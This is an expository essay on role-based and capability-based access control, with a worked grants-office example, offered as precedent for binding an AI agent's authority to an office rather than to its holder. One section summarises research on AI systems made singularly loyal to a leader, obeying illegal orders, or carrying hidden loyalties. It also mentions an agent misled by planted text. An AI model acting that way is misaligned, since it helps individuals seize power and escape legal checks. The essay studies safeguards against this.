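# Role-based and capability-based access control as precedents for authority tied to an office

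## Access control, offices and the people who hold them

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what, such as open a file, change a record or release a payment. Any computer that several people share needs some form of it. The system first authenticates each person by checking, usually with a password or a card, that she is who she claims to be. Access control then uses that identity to decide whether she may perform a given operation on a given object.

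Organisations rarely want access to depend only on who a person is. A bank, for example, wants its current branch manager to be able to approve loans and last year's manager to be unable to. Engineers have spent about fifty years building systems meant to work this way, with mixed results. Their record bears on the newer problem of building an AI system that serves an office (a position with defined powers and duties) rather than the officeholder, the person who fills it for a time.

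### The access matrix

The example here is an invented public grants office. It has 12 caseworkers who read and decide applications, 3 payment approvers who release the money, 2 auditors who check afterwards what the others did, and 1 director. It also runs an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can act through other software. The agent reads applications, drafts decisions and prepares payments. Ruiz is a caseworker, Novak an approver, Tan an auditor and Hall the director.

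Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described arrangements of this sort as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for someone or something that can act, each column for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the operations open to that row on that column. Here is a piece of the grants office's matrix, for application number 417:

| | Application 417 | Decision 417 | Payment order 417 | Activity log |
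|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz, caseworker | read | read, write, issue | | |
| Novak, payment approver | | read | read, approve | |
| Tan, auditor | read | read | read | read |
| Hall, director | read | read | read | |
| AI agent | read | read, write | create | |

Each entry is a permission, meaning approval to perform one kind of operation on one or more objects. An empty cell means no access. Novak has permission to approve payment order 417. The agent can create that order and draft the decision, but it can't approve the order or issue the decision.

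Nobody stores the whole table. The office's table has 19 rows, including one for the agent. If the office handles 1,000 applications a year, with three objects for each plus the log, the table has 3,001 columns and 57,019 cells. Most cells are empty because eleven of the twelve caseworkers do not work on any given application. Lampson pointed out that real matrices are sparse in this way and that a designer can split them by row or by column.

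Splitting the matrix by column produces access-control lists. Each object has a list of who may do what to it, so the list for payment order 417 names the three approvers, the two auditors, Hall and the agent, with the operations open to each. Splitting the matrix by row gives each person or program a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name an object and authorise the holder to use it. (This sense of "capability" is unrelated to an AI model's skill.) Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which compares a list to a store clerk checking the names of credit customers and a token to the key of a locked door.

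Access lists and capability tokens hold the same information when they are first created, but they differ once people come and go. With lists, an auditor can find out who can release payment 417 by reading one list, and an administrator can stop Novak by deleting his name from it, so that his next attempt fails. Tokens make both jobs harder. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial, explains that a holder can copy a token and pass it on without the owner's knowledge, that the owner can't disable copies he can't find, and that a full account of who has access requires searching the entire system. But if Ruiz resigns and the office wants to know everything she could reach, checking her tokens is easier than checking the lists, since her name may be on hundreds of them.

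Most systems combine access control lists with capabilities. They check the list at the start of a session and issue temporary tokens, which later checks accept without consulting the list again. This is faster, but changes to the list don't affect tokens already in use.

### Principals and permissions

A principal is the person, program or organisation that holds permissions and on whose authority an action takes place. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "the unit of accountability in a computer system" and did not equate it with a human being at a keyboard. One person may need two principals. If Novak also covers for an absent caseworker, he is safer doing the casework under a separate principal that has no power over payments, so that a mistake in it can't release money. Several people can also share one principal. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a database that can be changed only through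 a principal that no committee member can use without the agreement of all the others.

They also described a looser kind of sharing, the protection group. An administrator puts the group's name on the access-control list, and a second list records who belongs to it. The grants office could then write "payment approvers" on each payment order instead of three names. When Novak leaves, the administrator only has to delete one entry from the membership list. Naming a group is close to naming a job instead of a person, and the formal model of roles builds on this idea.

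Two principles from the tutorial matter most for what follows. Least privilege means that each user and program should hold only the permissions its task requires, mainly to limit damage. If the agent misreads an application, or an applicant plants misleading text in one, the worst it can do to the money is create a wrong payment order, which a human approver still has to pass. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that gain speed by reusing the result of an earlier check. If Novak passes a check on Monday and loses his post on Tuesday, a payment system still relying on Monday's result will let him approve payments on Wednesday.

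Under discretionary control, the person who creates an object decides who else may use it, so Ruiz could share her notes on application 417 with anyone she liked. Under mandatory control (the 1975 text calls it "nondiscretionary"), a rule she cannot change overrides her choice, for example a rule that no application file may leave the office. In arguing for mandatory control, Saltzer and Schroeder put more weight on borrowed programs than on disloyal staff. A program from an outside supplier has to read the data to be useful, and few organisations have the resources to inspect all of its code, so the sensible course is to run it where it cannot pass on what it reads. The grants office's AI agent is a borrowed program in this sense. If it ran under Ruiz's identity with only discretionary control, it could share anything she could.

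### Who may edit the table

Hall has no "approve" entry on the access list for payment order 417, but she may be able to add one and then release the money. Saltzer and Schroeder made this point with a user called O'Hara. To know whether he can reach a file, one must check whether he can change its access list, then whether he can change the list of people who may change it, and so on.

Saltzer and Schroeder compared two ways of controlling who can change an object's access list. In the first, the object's creator controls the list. If a key member of the finance department falls ill, her manager then has no way to give a colleague access to the budget file. In the second, administrators sit in a hierarchy and each can change any list below them. This solves that problem, but it also lets the people at the top give themselves access to anything. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the hierarchy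 matched how many organisations work, except that higher authority outside computers usually comes with a check. For example, a creditor needs a court order to take money from a debtor's account, and a manager may open an employee's locked cabinet only after signing for the key.

Their remedy was to attach a field to each list that triggers an extra step whenever someone tries to change the list. The system might log the change, hold it for a day, wait until a second person requests the same change, or wait for a signal from a designated third party. In the grants office, Hall could still make herself a payment approver, but only after an auditor had requested the same change. They admitted in 1975 that neither existing nor proposed systems had developed the idea very far.

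### The person and the office

The distinction between an office and its holder is much older than computers. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber made it the mark of what he called legal authority. Under this kind of authority, people owe obedience to an impersonal order of rules rather than to the individual official, and only within the sphere that the rules give to the office. He applied this to elected presidents as well as to clerks. The incumbent does not own the post and must account for the money and equipment that come with it. Weber contrasted this with traditional authority, where people owe personal loyalty to a chief, and warned that either type seldom appears in pure form.

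US federal court procedure also distinguishes an office from the person who holds it. Under Rule 25 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, when a public officer sued in an official capacity dies or resigns, the successor automatically takes the officer's place in the case. In *Kentucky v. Graham* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court generally treated such suits as suits against the government body itself, whereas a personal-capacity suit seeks to make the individual pay for what he or she did. So if the grants office were a US agency and a rejected applicant sued Hall as director, the next director would replace her in the case if she resigned, but she would remain the defendant in any claim against her personally.

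The access matrix has no such procedure. Hall's row contains "read" for application 417, but the cell doesn't record whether she has that permission as director or kept it from an earlier job as a caseworker. When she leaves, someone has to know which of her entries pass to the next director, which should end, and which were hers alone, such as access to her own pay records. At a handover, the successor must gain the office's permissions and the predecessor must lose them. The first tends to get done because a director who can't open the files will soon complain, but nobody complains when a former director can still open them. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same asymmetry in software, where a mistake that refuses access is found quickly but a mistake that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use.

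### Loyal machines

Human staff provide a safeguard that an access matrix does not record. If Hall told the caseworkers to refuse every application from a district that had voted against the governing party, some would decline or tell a journalist, even though they all have permission to issue refusals.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how advanced AI could remove that safeguard. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse orders, and that advanced AI could replace those people with systems "singularly loyal" to one leader. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first, and the robots obey some illegal orders. In another, a popular president deploys AI throughout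 the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks for legality.

Davidson and his co-authors do not think this will happen by default, and they expect real pressure for government systems to follow the law. But they worry that the right behaviour is hard to write down. A leader's authority is legitimate for most purposes, so a designer can't just have the system ignore it. Law, instructions and morality conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves disagree about what is legal. The report recommends, among other things, that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that government AI not serve partisan interests, and that no single person direct enough military AI to seize power.

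O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI agents doing civil servants' work "may be perfectly obedient to their principal", meaning the president and his senior officers. A human official may refuse to break the law out of conviction or fear of prosecution under a later president, and has some legal protection against dismissal for refusing. Officials also leak, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter credit insiders who spoke up with exposing the abuses at Abu Ghraib. They see no reason to expect AI systems to refuse or leak unless the law requires it. They do not regard a stronger executive as bad in itself, though, and they leave open how much of the friction in a human bureaucracy protects liberty.

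It is less settled how soon this will matter. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the danger depended on AI far more advanced than what existed then. A year later O'Keefe and colleagues judged that many of the risks they list could arise from systems that already existed or were under development. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, with 1,818 deployed or in pilot, though presumably most are much simpler than the agents the legal scholars have in mind. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, wants government AI to be loyal to the law and not to any particular official. It adds that the only agencies in a position to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has the means and the motive to plant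 them.

"Obedient to the president" can mean obedient to the office or to the person, and the grants office example shows how much these differ. An agent bound to the office of director would work for whoever succeeds Hall, stop taking her orders on the day she left, and refuse orders outside a director's powers even while she held the post. An agent bound to Hall would do none of these things. Access control can handle the handover and withhold permissions that the office should never have. It is much less useful against the order about the disfavoured district, which misuses a power the office does hold.

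Four questions apply to any arrangement that is supposed to tie authority to an office:

1. What does the authority attach to? It might be Hall's personal account, the job of director, a set of facts about the request, or a token that works for whoever holds it.
2. Who can change that attachment? If Hall can appoint payment approvers, she has some control over payments whatever her own row contains.
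3. How does it fail? A former approver may keep his access, an outsider may take on an approver's identity, or the agent may use its own permissions for an applicant's purposes.
4. What repairs the failure, and how long does the repair take? Deleting a name from a list takes a moment once somebody notices that it is there.

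## The NIST standard: permissions attached to roles

Hall's row in the access matrix does not record which permissions she holds as director. Role-based access control (RBAC) adds the job to the system as a role, a named job function such as caseworker or director. An administrator attaches permissions to the role and makes people members of it, and nobody gets a permission any other way. Hall can open application 417 because she is a member of Director, and she loses that access when her membership ends.

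Programmers had written role checks into particular applications since the 1970s, each in their own way. The general model comes mostly from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn set it out in 1992. It became a national standard in 2004.

### Who owns the files

The best-known American security criteria of the time came from the Defense Department and covered two kinds of access control: discretionary control, and a form of mandatory control that compared a document's secrecy label with the reader's clearance. Few civilian organisations needed secrecy labels, so people generally assumed that discretionary control suited such organisations.

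Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, thought this was a mistake. Discretionary control makes sense if the people who use a file own it, but in many companies and agencies the organisation owns the information. Ruiz may have typed every word of her notes on application 417, but they are the office's notes, and it isn't up to her whether a friend at another agency can see them. Similarly, a doctor in a hospital can prescribe medicine but can't pass that power on to a nurse. Ferraiolo and Kuhn also thought that system administrators should assign people to roles by applying rules from law, ethics, regulation or accepted practice, rather than by their own preferences.

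RBAC software can't guarantee that access control is non-discretionary. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues described RBAC as neutral between policies in *Role-Based Access Control Models* (1996). If individual users can choose who joins a role or what the role may do, the system is discretionary again, even if it is sold as RBAC.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn also changed what a permission covers. A bank teller recording a deposit and an accounting supervisor correcting one may need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs, which write different things to the log. So Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave roles transactions, each consisting of a program and the data it works on. For the grants office, this suggests replacing general permission to write to the decisions file with an "issue a decision" permission, which runs a program that does only that.

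### Why "only if"

The 1992 model has three rules. Let s be a subject (someone using the system) and t a transaction, and let exec(s, t) mean that s can run t now. AR(s) is the role s is using now, RA(s) is the set of roles s may use, and TA(r) is the set of transactions that belong to role r.

1. Role assignment: exec(s, t) ⇒ AR(s) ≠ ∅. Anyone who runs a transaction has some active role.
2. Role authorisation: AR(s) ⊆ RA(s). The active role is one that the subject may use.
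3. Transaction authorisation: exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s)). The transaction belongs to the active role.

If Ruiz can issue decision 417, then she is working in some role, she is allowed to use that role, and the role includes issuing decisions. All three conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not guarantee that she can issue the decision. Ferraiolo and Kuhn intended this, and they give the example of a trainee who belongs to the Supervisor role but may run only some of a supervisor's transactions until the training is over.

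The gap matters a good deal in practice. A critic objected in 2008 that being a doctor is not enough to justify opening a patient's chart, since the doctor should also be treating that patient. NIST replied on its page of frequently asked questions, *Role Based Access Control*, that the 1992 wording already left room for this, because designers can add any further condition they like at the moment of access. The grants office has the same problem. It handles 1,000 applications a year, or about 83 for each caseworker. If the Caseworker role carries permission to read applications, Ruiz can read all 1,000, whereas her row in the matrix covered only her own. "Only if" lets the office add a rule that she must be the caseworker on the file. It does not supply the rule, and NIST left the mechanism to designers. (Attribute-based control, which hospitals use for this purpose, is one such mechanism.)

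The wording has an odder consequence too. A system that refused every request from everybody would satisfy all three rules.

### From groups to a national standard

Roles look a lot like the protection groups that Saltzer and Schroeder described, and for some years people argued about whether the two differed. Sandhu and Feinstein (1994), in *A Three Tier Architecture for Role-Based Access Control*, reported that there was still no consensus on what RBAC meant. Two years later Sandhu and colleagues drew a distinction that has lasted, defining a group as a collection of users and a role as a collection of both users and permissions. On Unix, for example, an administrator can quickly look up a group's members, but to learn what the group can do she generally has to search every file on the machine. A role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to find, and only a few people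 should control them.

"Role-Based Access Control Models" (1996) sorts the features of role-based access control into four models. RBAC0 has users, roles, permissions and sessions. RBAC1 adds a hierarchy to RBAC0, so that some roles inherit permissions from others. RBAC2 instead adds constraints to RBAC0, such as a rule that two roles may not share a member. RBAC3 combines RBAC1 and RBAC2.

NIST proposed a standard in 2000 that drew on both the 1992 and 1996 work. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues published a revised version in 2001, *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved the final text, *Role Based Access Control* (2004), on February 3, 2004. The edition now in force is INCITS's *Role Based Access Control* (2012). INCITS, the committee that maintains the standard, reaffirmed this edition in 2022.

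Buyers can also use the standard as a checklist. A product must have the core features, while the hierarchy and separation rules are optional. A conforming product must be able to list who holds a role, such as director, but it doesn't have to be able to list the role's permissions. Ferraiolo and colleagues thought this second list highly desirable but left it optional because many well-accepted products couldn't produce it.

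### The model in symbols

The standard starts from four sets: USERS, ROLES, OPS (operations) and OBS (objects). A permission is a set of operation-object pairs, such as reading applications, so the set of all possible permissions is PRMS = 2^(OPS × OBS). The rest of the model builds on two relations that connect these sets.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the grants office |
|---|---|---|
| UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES | which people are members of which roles | (Ruiz, Caseworker), (Novak, Approver) |
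| PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES | which permissions belong to which roles | (issue decisions, Caseworker) |
| session_roles(s) | the roles switched on in session s | {Caseworker} |
| r₁ ≽ r₂ | r₁ is senior to r₂ and inherits its permissions | Director ≽ File Reader |
| (rs, n) | a limit: fewer than n roles from the set rs | ({Caseworker, Approver}, 2) |

Suppose a caseworker's job takes 40 permissions. If the office grants them directly to 12 caseworkers, it must keep 12 × 40 = 480 grants correct. With a role, it keeps 40 permission assignments (PA) and 12 user assignments (UA), or 52 in total. When a caseworker named Ruiz leaves and another arrives, direct grants require 40 deletions and 40 additions, or 80 changes. With the role, the office makes two changes, deleting (Ruiz, Caseworker) and adding the same entry for her successor. If caseworkers need a forty-first permission, the office makes one change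 instead of 12.

For a post with a single holder, the role saves no work at first. If Hall's job also takes 40 permissions, the office needs 40 direct grants, or 41 entries with a role. At the handover, the role again reduces 80 changes to two, and nobody has to work out which of Hall's permissions came with the job, because those are the ones in the Director role.

The two changes are still separate, however, and an administrator can add the successor and forget to remove Hall. Sandhu and colleagues described a constraint that would help, a cap on the number of members a role may have, and gave the chairman of a department as an example. If Director can have only one member, the system will refuse to add the successor until somebody removes Hall. A cap works less well for caseworkers, since a limit of 12 has no effect while the office is short-staffed. Sandhu and colleagues thought a minimum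 was harder to enforce, because the system may have no way of knowing that a member has disappeared. The 2004 standard includes neither limit, and its constraints cover only combinations of roles.

The arithmetic also leaves out the work of deciding which 40 permissions a caseworker needs. In *RBAC Standard Rationale* (2007), Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu wrote that the main problem the standard's users reported was building roles and hierarchies, and that researchers and practitioners agreed this was difficult and costly.

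### Switching roles on

A role gives its members permissions only while it is active in a session. When Novak logs in, the system opens a session with a default set of roles, and he can add or drop roles as he works. Formally, session_roles(s) must be a subset of the roles that UA gives to the session's user. The user's permissions in the session are the union of those of its active roles. A person with a powerful role can therefore leave it inactive until she needs it.

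Saltzer and Schroeder would have given Novak a second principal to use when he does casework. RBAC instead gives him one identity and two roles, and he activates the role he needs. The single identity is essential because, as Sandhu and colleagues warned, a system counts a person with two user identifiers as two people, so rules about which roles a person may combine stop working.

The standard requires that a session be able to hold several roles at once, but engineers have disagreed about whether it should. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, argued for accepting products that allow only one. A one-role system requires extra work to permit a combination of powers, while a many-role system requires extra work to forbid one, so any combination the administrator overlooks stays open. In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu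 replied that one-role systems push administrators into creating bloated roles that cover whole jobs, or into giving people several accounts. Sandhu and Feinstein had earlier argued for both designs. They said a lawyer qualified in tax and criminal law shouldn't have to keep switching roles on a case that needs both, but a physician who is also a patient should keep those roles apart.

Neither side of the 2007 exchange offered measurements, and both relied on guesses about what busy administrators do. But limiting each session to one role has a clear advantage for an arrangement meant to tie authority to an office. When Novak has both of his roles active, a request succeeds if either role permits it, so the session combines the authority of both offices.

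As formally defined, the command that removes a member from a role also ends the member's current session. But the accompanying text calls this an implementation decision, and ANSI allows a product to end the session, switch the role off, or let the session finish normally. If Novak loses his post on Tuesday while he is logged in, a product that lets the session finish will go on accepting his approvals until he logs out, and it will still conform to the standard.

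### The director who inherits everything

Separation of duty is a rule that no single person may hold, or use together, roles that would let them complete a sensitive act alone. The usual example is a payment that one person starts and another authorises, so that fraud takes at least two people.

The static form limits membership. The office writes a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of at least two roles and n is at least 2, and no user may belong to n or more roles in the set. Li and colleagues give a tidier version of the formula than the standard does. For every such pair and every user u,

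|assigned_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n.

A larger n gives a looser rule. Ferraiolo and colleagues mention an organisation that splits purchasing into four roles and lets nobody hold three or more of them. That rule would pair the set of four roles with n = 3. The grants office wants the strict rule ({Caseworker, Approver}, 2), so that nobody who decides applications can release money. If an administrator tries to make Ruiz an approver, the system rejects the assignment.

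Role hierarchies complicate this. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital, a Doctor can do everything an Intern can, and an Intern everything a Healer can, which saves listing the common permissions three times. Mathematically the hierarchy is a partial order. Every role counts as inheriting from itself, inheritance carries through a chain, and two different roles can't inherit from each other. A senior role gets its juniors' permissions, and its members count as members of the junior roles:

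authorized_users(r) = {u : r′ ≽ r and (u, r′) ∈ UA for some role r′}.

(The standard's companion formula for permissions contains a slip, which Li and colleagues corrected. Its ≽ sign points the wrong way, so a literal reader would give every caseworker the director's permissions.)

The grants office cannot keep the static rule and also put Hall at the top of its hierarchy, with Director ≽ Caseworker and Director ≽ Approver. That position seems natural for her because she is in charge of both roles. But authorized_users(Caseworker) would then consist of the 12 caseworkers and Hall, and authorized_users(Approver) would consist of the 3 approvers and Hall. The static rule requires that these two sets have no member in common, so Hall's membership in both would violate it. She could approve a grant to her cousin and then pay it herself.

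Sandhu and colleagues encountered this problem in 1996, in the example of a project supervisor who inherits from both the programmers and the people who test their work. They thought some organisations would accept this arrangement, and left the question open. The 2001 proposal settled it by applying separation rules to inherited as well as direct membership. The ANSI standard adds that a static rule can't include two roles from the same chain of inheritance. This makes sense because every member of the senior role would break such a rule.

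So a superior can't simply inherit every power a subordinate has. Hall needs only the three read permissions from her row in the access matrix. The office can create a role called File Reader with those permissions and have Director and Auditor inherit from it. Sandhu and colleagues suggest a related device, the private role, for work that juniors should keep to themselves. If Ruiz and her colleagues get access to their unfinished drafts through a private role that no other role inherits, Hall sees a decision only when it is ready.

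Two loopholes remain. Some products pass permissions up the hierarchy without counting the senior person as a member of the junior roles. Li and colleagues point out that a static rule is easy to get round in such a product. Hall has the combined powers of Caseworker and Approver, while the system lists her as a member of neither. Even without a hierarchy, an administrator could put "issue decisions" and "approve payments" into the Director role. Hall would then hold both permissions through one role, which the rule doesn't prevent because it only restricts combinations of roles. Sandhu and colleagues had proposed companion limits on which permissions a role may receive, but the standard constrains only membership. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on which permissions the administrator puts into each role.

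Removing an inheritance link can also go wrong. Li and colleagues imagine a company that lets its engineers double as quality testers before a product release by having Engineer inherit from Tester. Architects, whose role inherits from Engineer, also gain the testers' permissions. After the release, the company deletes the link. The standard allows a product to keep the inheritances that followed from it, in which case the architects remain testers. It also allows a product to drop them all, in which case a project manager who had the testers' permissions in her own right may lose them. As with Hall's row in the matrix, the system records that a power exists but not the reason for it. Li and colleagues propose storing the links that somebody deliberately added and recomputing the rest each time.

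### Cashiers and supervisors

Static rules can be too strict for a small organisation. The grants office has 3 approvers, and under its static rule none of them can ever cover for a caseworker. Dynamic separation of duty lets a person belong to both roles but not use them together. It has the same form, (rs, n), applied to sessions instead of memberships:

|session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n for every session s.

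In the standard's example, set in a shop or bank, a supervisor can approve corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, and one employee may be qualified for both jobs. To switch from Cashier to Cashier Supervisor, she must first drop the Cashier role. This forces her to close the drawer, so she can never approve a correction to a drawer she has open.

If the pair ({Caseworker, Approver}, 2) is a dynamic rule, Novak can cover for Ruiz. On Monday he logs in as a caseworker and approves application 417. On Tuesday he logs in as an approver and releases the money for it. He never had both roles active in one session, so the rule lets him do both.

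Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 paper had a different dynamic rule that would have stopped Novak. It let the same person be both initiator and authoriser of payments, but nobody could authorise a payment he had initiated. The system therefore has to check the user's identity as well as his role, and record who did what to each payment. The standard's dynamic rule needs no such record, which makes it simpler to build. It suits the cash drawer, where closing the drawer ends the conflict, but not application 417, where the conflict lasts until somebody pays the grant. Under the 2004 standard, the office can choose a static rule that never lets Novak help out or a dynamic rule that lets him pay grants he approved himself.

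### People, duties and purposes

The 2001 proposal defines a user as a human being. Ferraiolo and colleagues note that the idea could extend to machines, networks or "intelligent autonomous agents", but leave these out for simplicity. Sandhu and colleagues had done the same with robots in 1996, and ANSI kept the definition in 2004.

The grants office can add its AI agent to USERS and give it a role, Drafter, with permission to read applications, write draft decisions and create payment orders, and every formula still works. But the reasons behind the formulas concern people. Ferraiolo and colleagues explain separation of duty as a way of making fraud depend on collusion, and they advise giving the separate tasks to individuals with different skills or divergent interests. If the office ran one copy of the agent as a caseworker and another as an approver, under two user names, it would satisfy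 the static rule. But the two copies would probably misread the same application in the same way, and a passage that misled one would be likely to mislead the other. Sandhu and colleagues require one identifier per human being, which has no obvious counterpart for a program that the office can copy at will.

The standard defines a role as a job function that carries some authority and responsibility, but only the authority appears in the formulas. Some researchers in the 1990s wanted roles to include duties, or tasks the holder must perform. Sandhu and colleagues left duties out of all four of their models because they thought the idea needed more research. As a result, a caseworker who never opens an application breaks no rule. They also left out the order of events, such as the steps that turn a purchase request into a purchase order. Unless the office adds a control of its own, nothing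 in the model stops Novak from approving payment order 417 before anyone has issued decision 417.

The standard also leaves out the purpose of an action. If Hall ordered Ruiz to refuse the disfavoured district and Ruiz obeyed, the system would check each refusal as usual, confirming that Ruiz is a member of Caseworker, that the role is active, and that it includes issuing decisions. Ruiz would pass this check, and so would an agent with the same role.

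## A European bank and Microsoft: access that outlasts a job

Dresdner Bank, a German bank, had been running a role system for two years when Ferraiolo and Kuhn published their model in 1992. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes how the system worked after a decade of use. The bank then had 50,659 employees and 1,459 branches.

Before 1990, most of the bank's mainframe applications kept their own files of who could do what. Staff entered each employee's rights by hand, separately for each application, which took a lot of work and led to errors. The bank found no suitable product to buy, so it built its own system, the FUB (*Funktionale Berechtigung*, roughly "authorisation by function").

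### Roles from the personnel file

A role at the bank combined an employee's official position and job function, so a financial analyst with the rank of Group Manager had a different role from a financial analyst with the rank of Clerk. The personnel database already recorded each employee's position, function, and branch or department, and a program copied this data into the FUB every night. When someone opened one of the 60 or more connected applications, the application retrieved that person's rights from the FUB in about 85 milliseconds.

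When the personnel department recorded that a clerk had changed jobs, his access changed by the next day. When he left the bank, his roles ended without an administrator having to remember to remove them. Schaad and colleagues admired this but noticed that deleting a person from the personnel database also deleted his work, so the bank needed extra safeguards for files that others still wanted.

The bank also split up the power to change access. The personnel department defined the roles and decided who held them. Each application's administrators decided which rights existed and gave them numbers, so that 203, for example, meant opening a new customer account. The FUB's administrators connected roles to applications and saw only the numbers. Creating a powerful role and giving it to a friend would have required people in several departments.

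### The 34.9 million roles the bank avoided

The bank had 65 official positions and 368 job functions, which allow 65 × 368 = 23,920 combinations. Most make no sense (nobody is both a secretary and a board member), and the bank used about 1,300 as roles. Cleaners, caterers and some other staff did not use the system, which left about 40,000 users, or about 31 per role.

Now suppose the bank wanted a financial adviser to see accounts only at his own branch. The obvious way is to make the branch part of the role, so that "adviser in Leipzig" and "adviser in Bonn" become different roles. The number of possible combinations is then

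65 × 368 × 1,459 = 34,899,280.

Most of those would also stay empty, but the roles in use would multiply too, a problem engineers call role explosion. If 200 branches had advisers of the same rank, one role would become 200, identical except for the branch. To change what advisers may do, somebody would have to edit all 200.

The bank avoided it by leaving the branch out of the role. The system passed the adviser's branch to the applications that needed it, and those applications blocked him from accounts at other branches. This check compares facts about the person with facts about the account, as attribute-based control does. The FUB couldn't record limits on amounts, such as an employee's authority to sign contracts only up to 100,000 marks, and the bank listed this among the problems it wanted to fix.

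Some companies now have about one role for every three people, ten times the bank's ratio. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (identity and access management), describes a financial company with 2,385 roles for 7,344 users and a maker of pharmaceutical technology with 13,801 roles for 35,559 digital identities. The comparison is rough because these companies may count smaller bundles of permissions as roles and one person can hold many of them, but somebody still has to keep every role's definition correct.

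### Covering for a colleague

The bank meant each employee to have one role. In practice an employee could have up to four, for instance when covering for a sick colleague. The FUB had no sessions in which to switch roles on and off, so anyone who logged in got the rights of all their roles at once. The bank also had no rules for covering an absent colleague. It couldn't lend someone only part of that colleague's access, and it couldn't handle an employee standing in for two people whose duties it wanted to keep apart.

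The administrators' form had a "valid until" field next to each role. In the screenshot that Schaad and colleagues published, the role starts on 11 January 1999 and the end date is blank. One screenshot can't show how often administrators left the field blank. But where they did, and the personnel record hadn't changed, the role stayed until someone removed it.

Consultants, freelancers and temporary staff, several hundred at any time, were a bigger gap because they weren't in the personnel database. FUB staff created accounts for them and connected applications to those accounts directly instead of through roles, so the separation between departments broke down. When a consultant left, FUB staff usually deactivated the account but kept it, since many consultants soon came back. The bank knew about the problem and planned to address it.

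The automatic removal of access was only as reliable as the personnel record behind it. It worked well for people who left or changed jobs permanently, but much less well for temporary arrangements and outsiders.

### How one employee collects 86 permissions

Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions that a person or program no longer needs. Suppose the grants office has no nightly feed and gives permissions directly to people. Tan, now an auditor, started there as a caseworker and has since moved three times, once temporarily. The numbers are invented. The jobs' permissions overlap because everyone needs email, the staff directory and some of the same files.

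| Stage | Permissions the job needs | Newly granted | Tan now holds | No longer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins as a caseworker | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Becomes a payment approver | 30 | 18 | 58 | 28 |
| Covers for Hall for six weeks, then returns to approving | 40, then 30 | 18 | 76 | 46 |
| Becomes an auditor | 25 | 10 | 86 | 61 |

Everyone involved acted reasonably. At each stage, a manager requested the permissions Tan lacked so that he could start work. Nobody was responsible for removing his old permissions, and his former team may have liked being able to ask him for help with an old case. After three moves, he doesn't need 71% of his permissions for his present job. He can approve a grant application, pay the grant and then audit both steps.

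With roles, an administrator could remove Tan's old access by deleting three of Tan's four memberships, but she would still have to do it. The office's static separation-of-duty rule would force one of those deletions when Tan moved from casework to approving payments. The rule does not cover pairs of roles that nobody thought to list as conflicting.

### People who have left

Access should be easiest to remove when someone leaves, since the last day is known and there is no new job to consider. Yet auditors of US agencies have been finding failures to remove it for decades. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), published *Former Employees Had Access to Internal Revenue Service Credit Cards and Computers* in April 2000. The IRS later brought in a central system for authorising accounts. In 2005, TIGTA reported in *Managers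 and System Administrators Need to Limit Employees' Access to Computer Systems* that the same three problems remained because managers and administrators weren't following the new system's procedures. One was that accounts stayed open after people left, transferred or changed duties.

TIGTA later published *Access to Government Facilities and Computers Is Not Always Removed* (2016), *Access to Facilities and Sensitive Taxpayer Information Was Not Always Revoked* (2020) and *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024). The last concerns contractors, whom the German bank had also left out of its automatic removal.

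Auditors at the Department of Homeland Security have found that many people kept their access after leaving their jobs. In a statistical sample of 297 people who left US Citizenship and Immigration Services in the 2021 fiscal year, 98 (33%) still had access, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. At the Federal Emergency Management Agency, HSToday reported, 75% of the leavers' accounts that the auditors examined remained active after the person's last working day. A third audit covered all 137,375 holders of the department's access cards who left between the 2018 and 2021 fiscal years. According to FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors*, the department revoked 51% of the cards within its own 18-hour limit and 22% late. It may never have revoked the other 27%, about 37,000 cards.

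These percentages measure different things. An account that closes a day late counts as a failure in the emergency agency's figure, and a former employee with a working card may have no working password. None of the percentages covers people like Tan, who changed jobs but stayed with the same employer. The auditors also found that the immigration agency had no adequate process for checking people's access after they moved between its offices.

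### The old test application

A program has no departure date to prompt someone to remove its access. On 12 January 2024 Microsoft's security team detected intruders in the company's email. Microsoft (2024) identified them as Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They had been inside since late November and had copied emails from senior executives and from security and legal staff. At first they seem to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

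Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) gives the steps:

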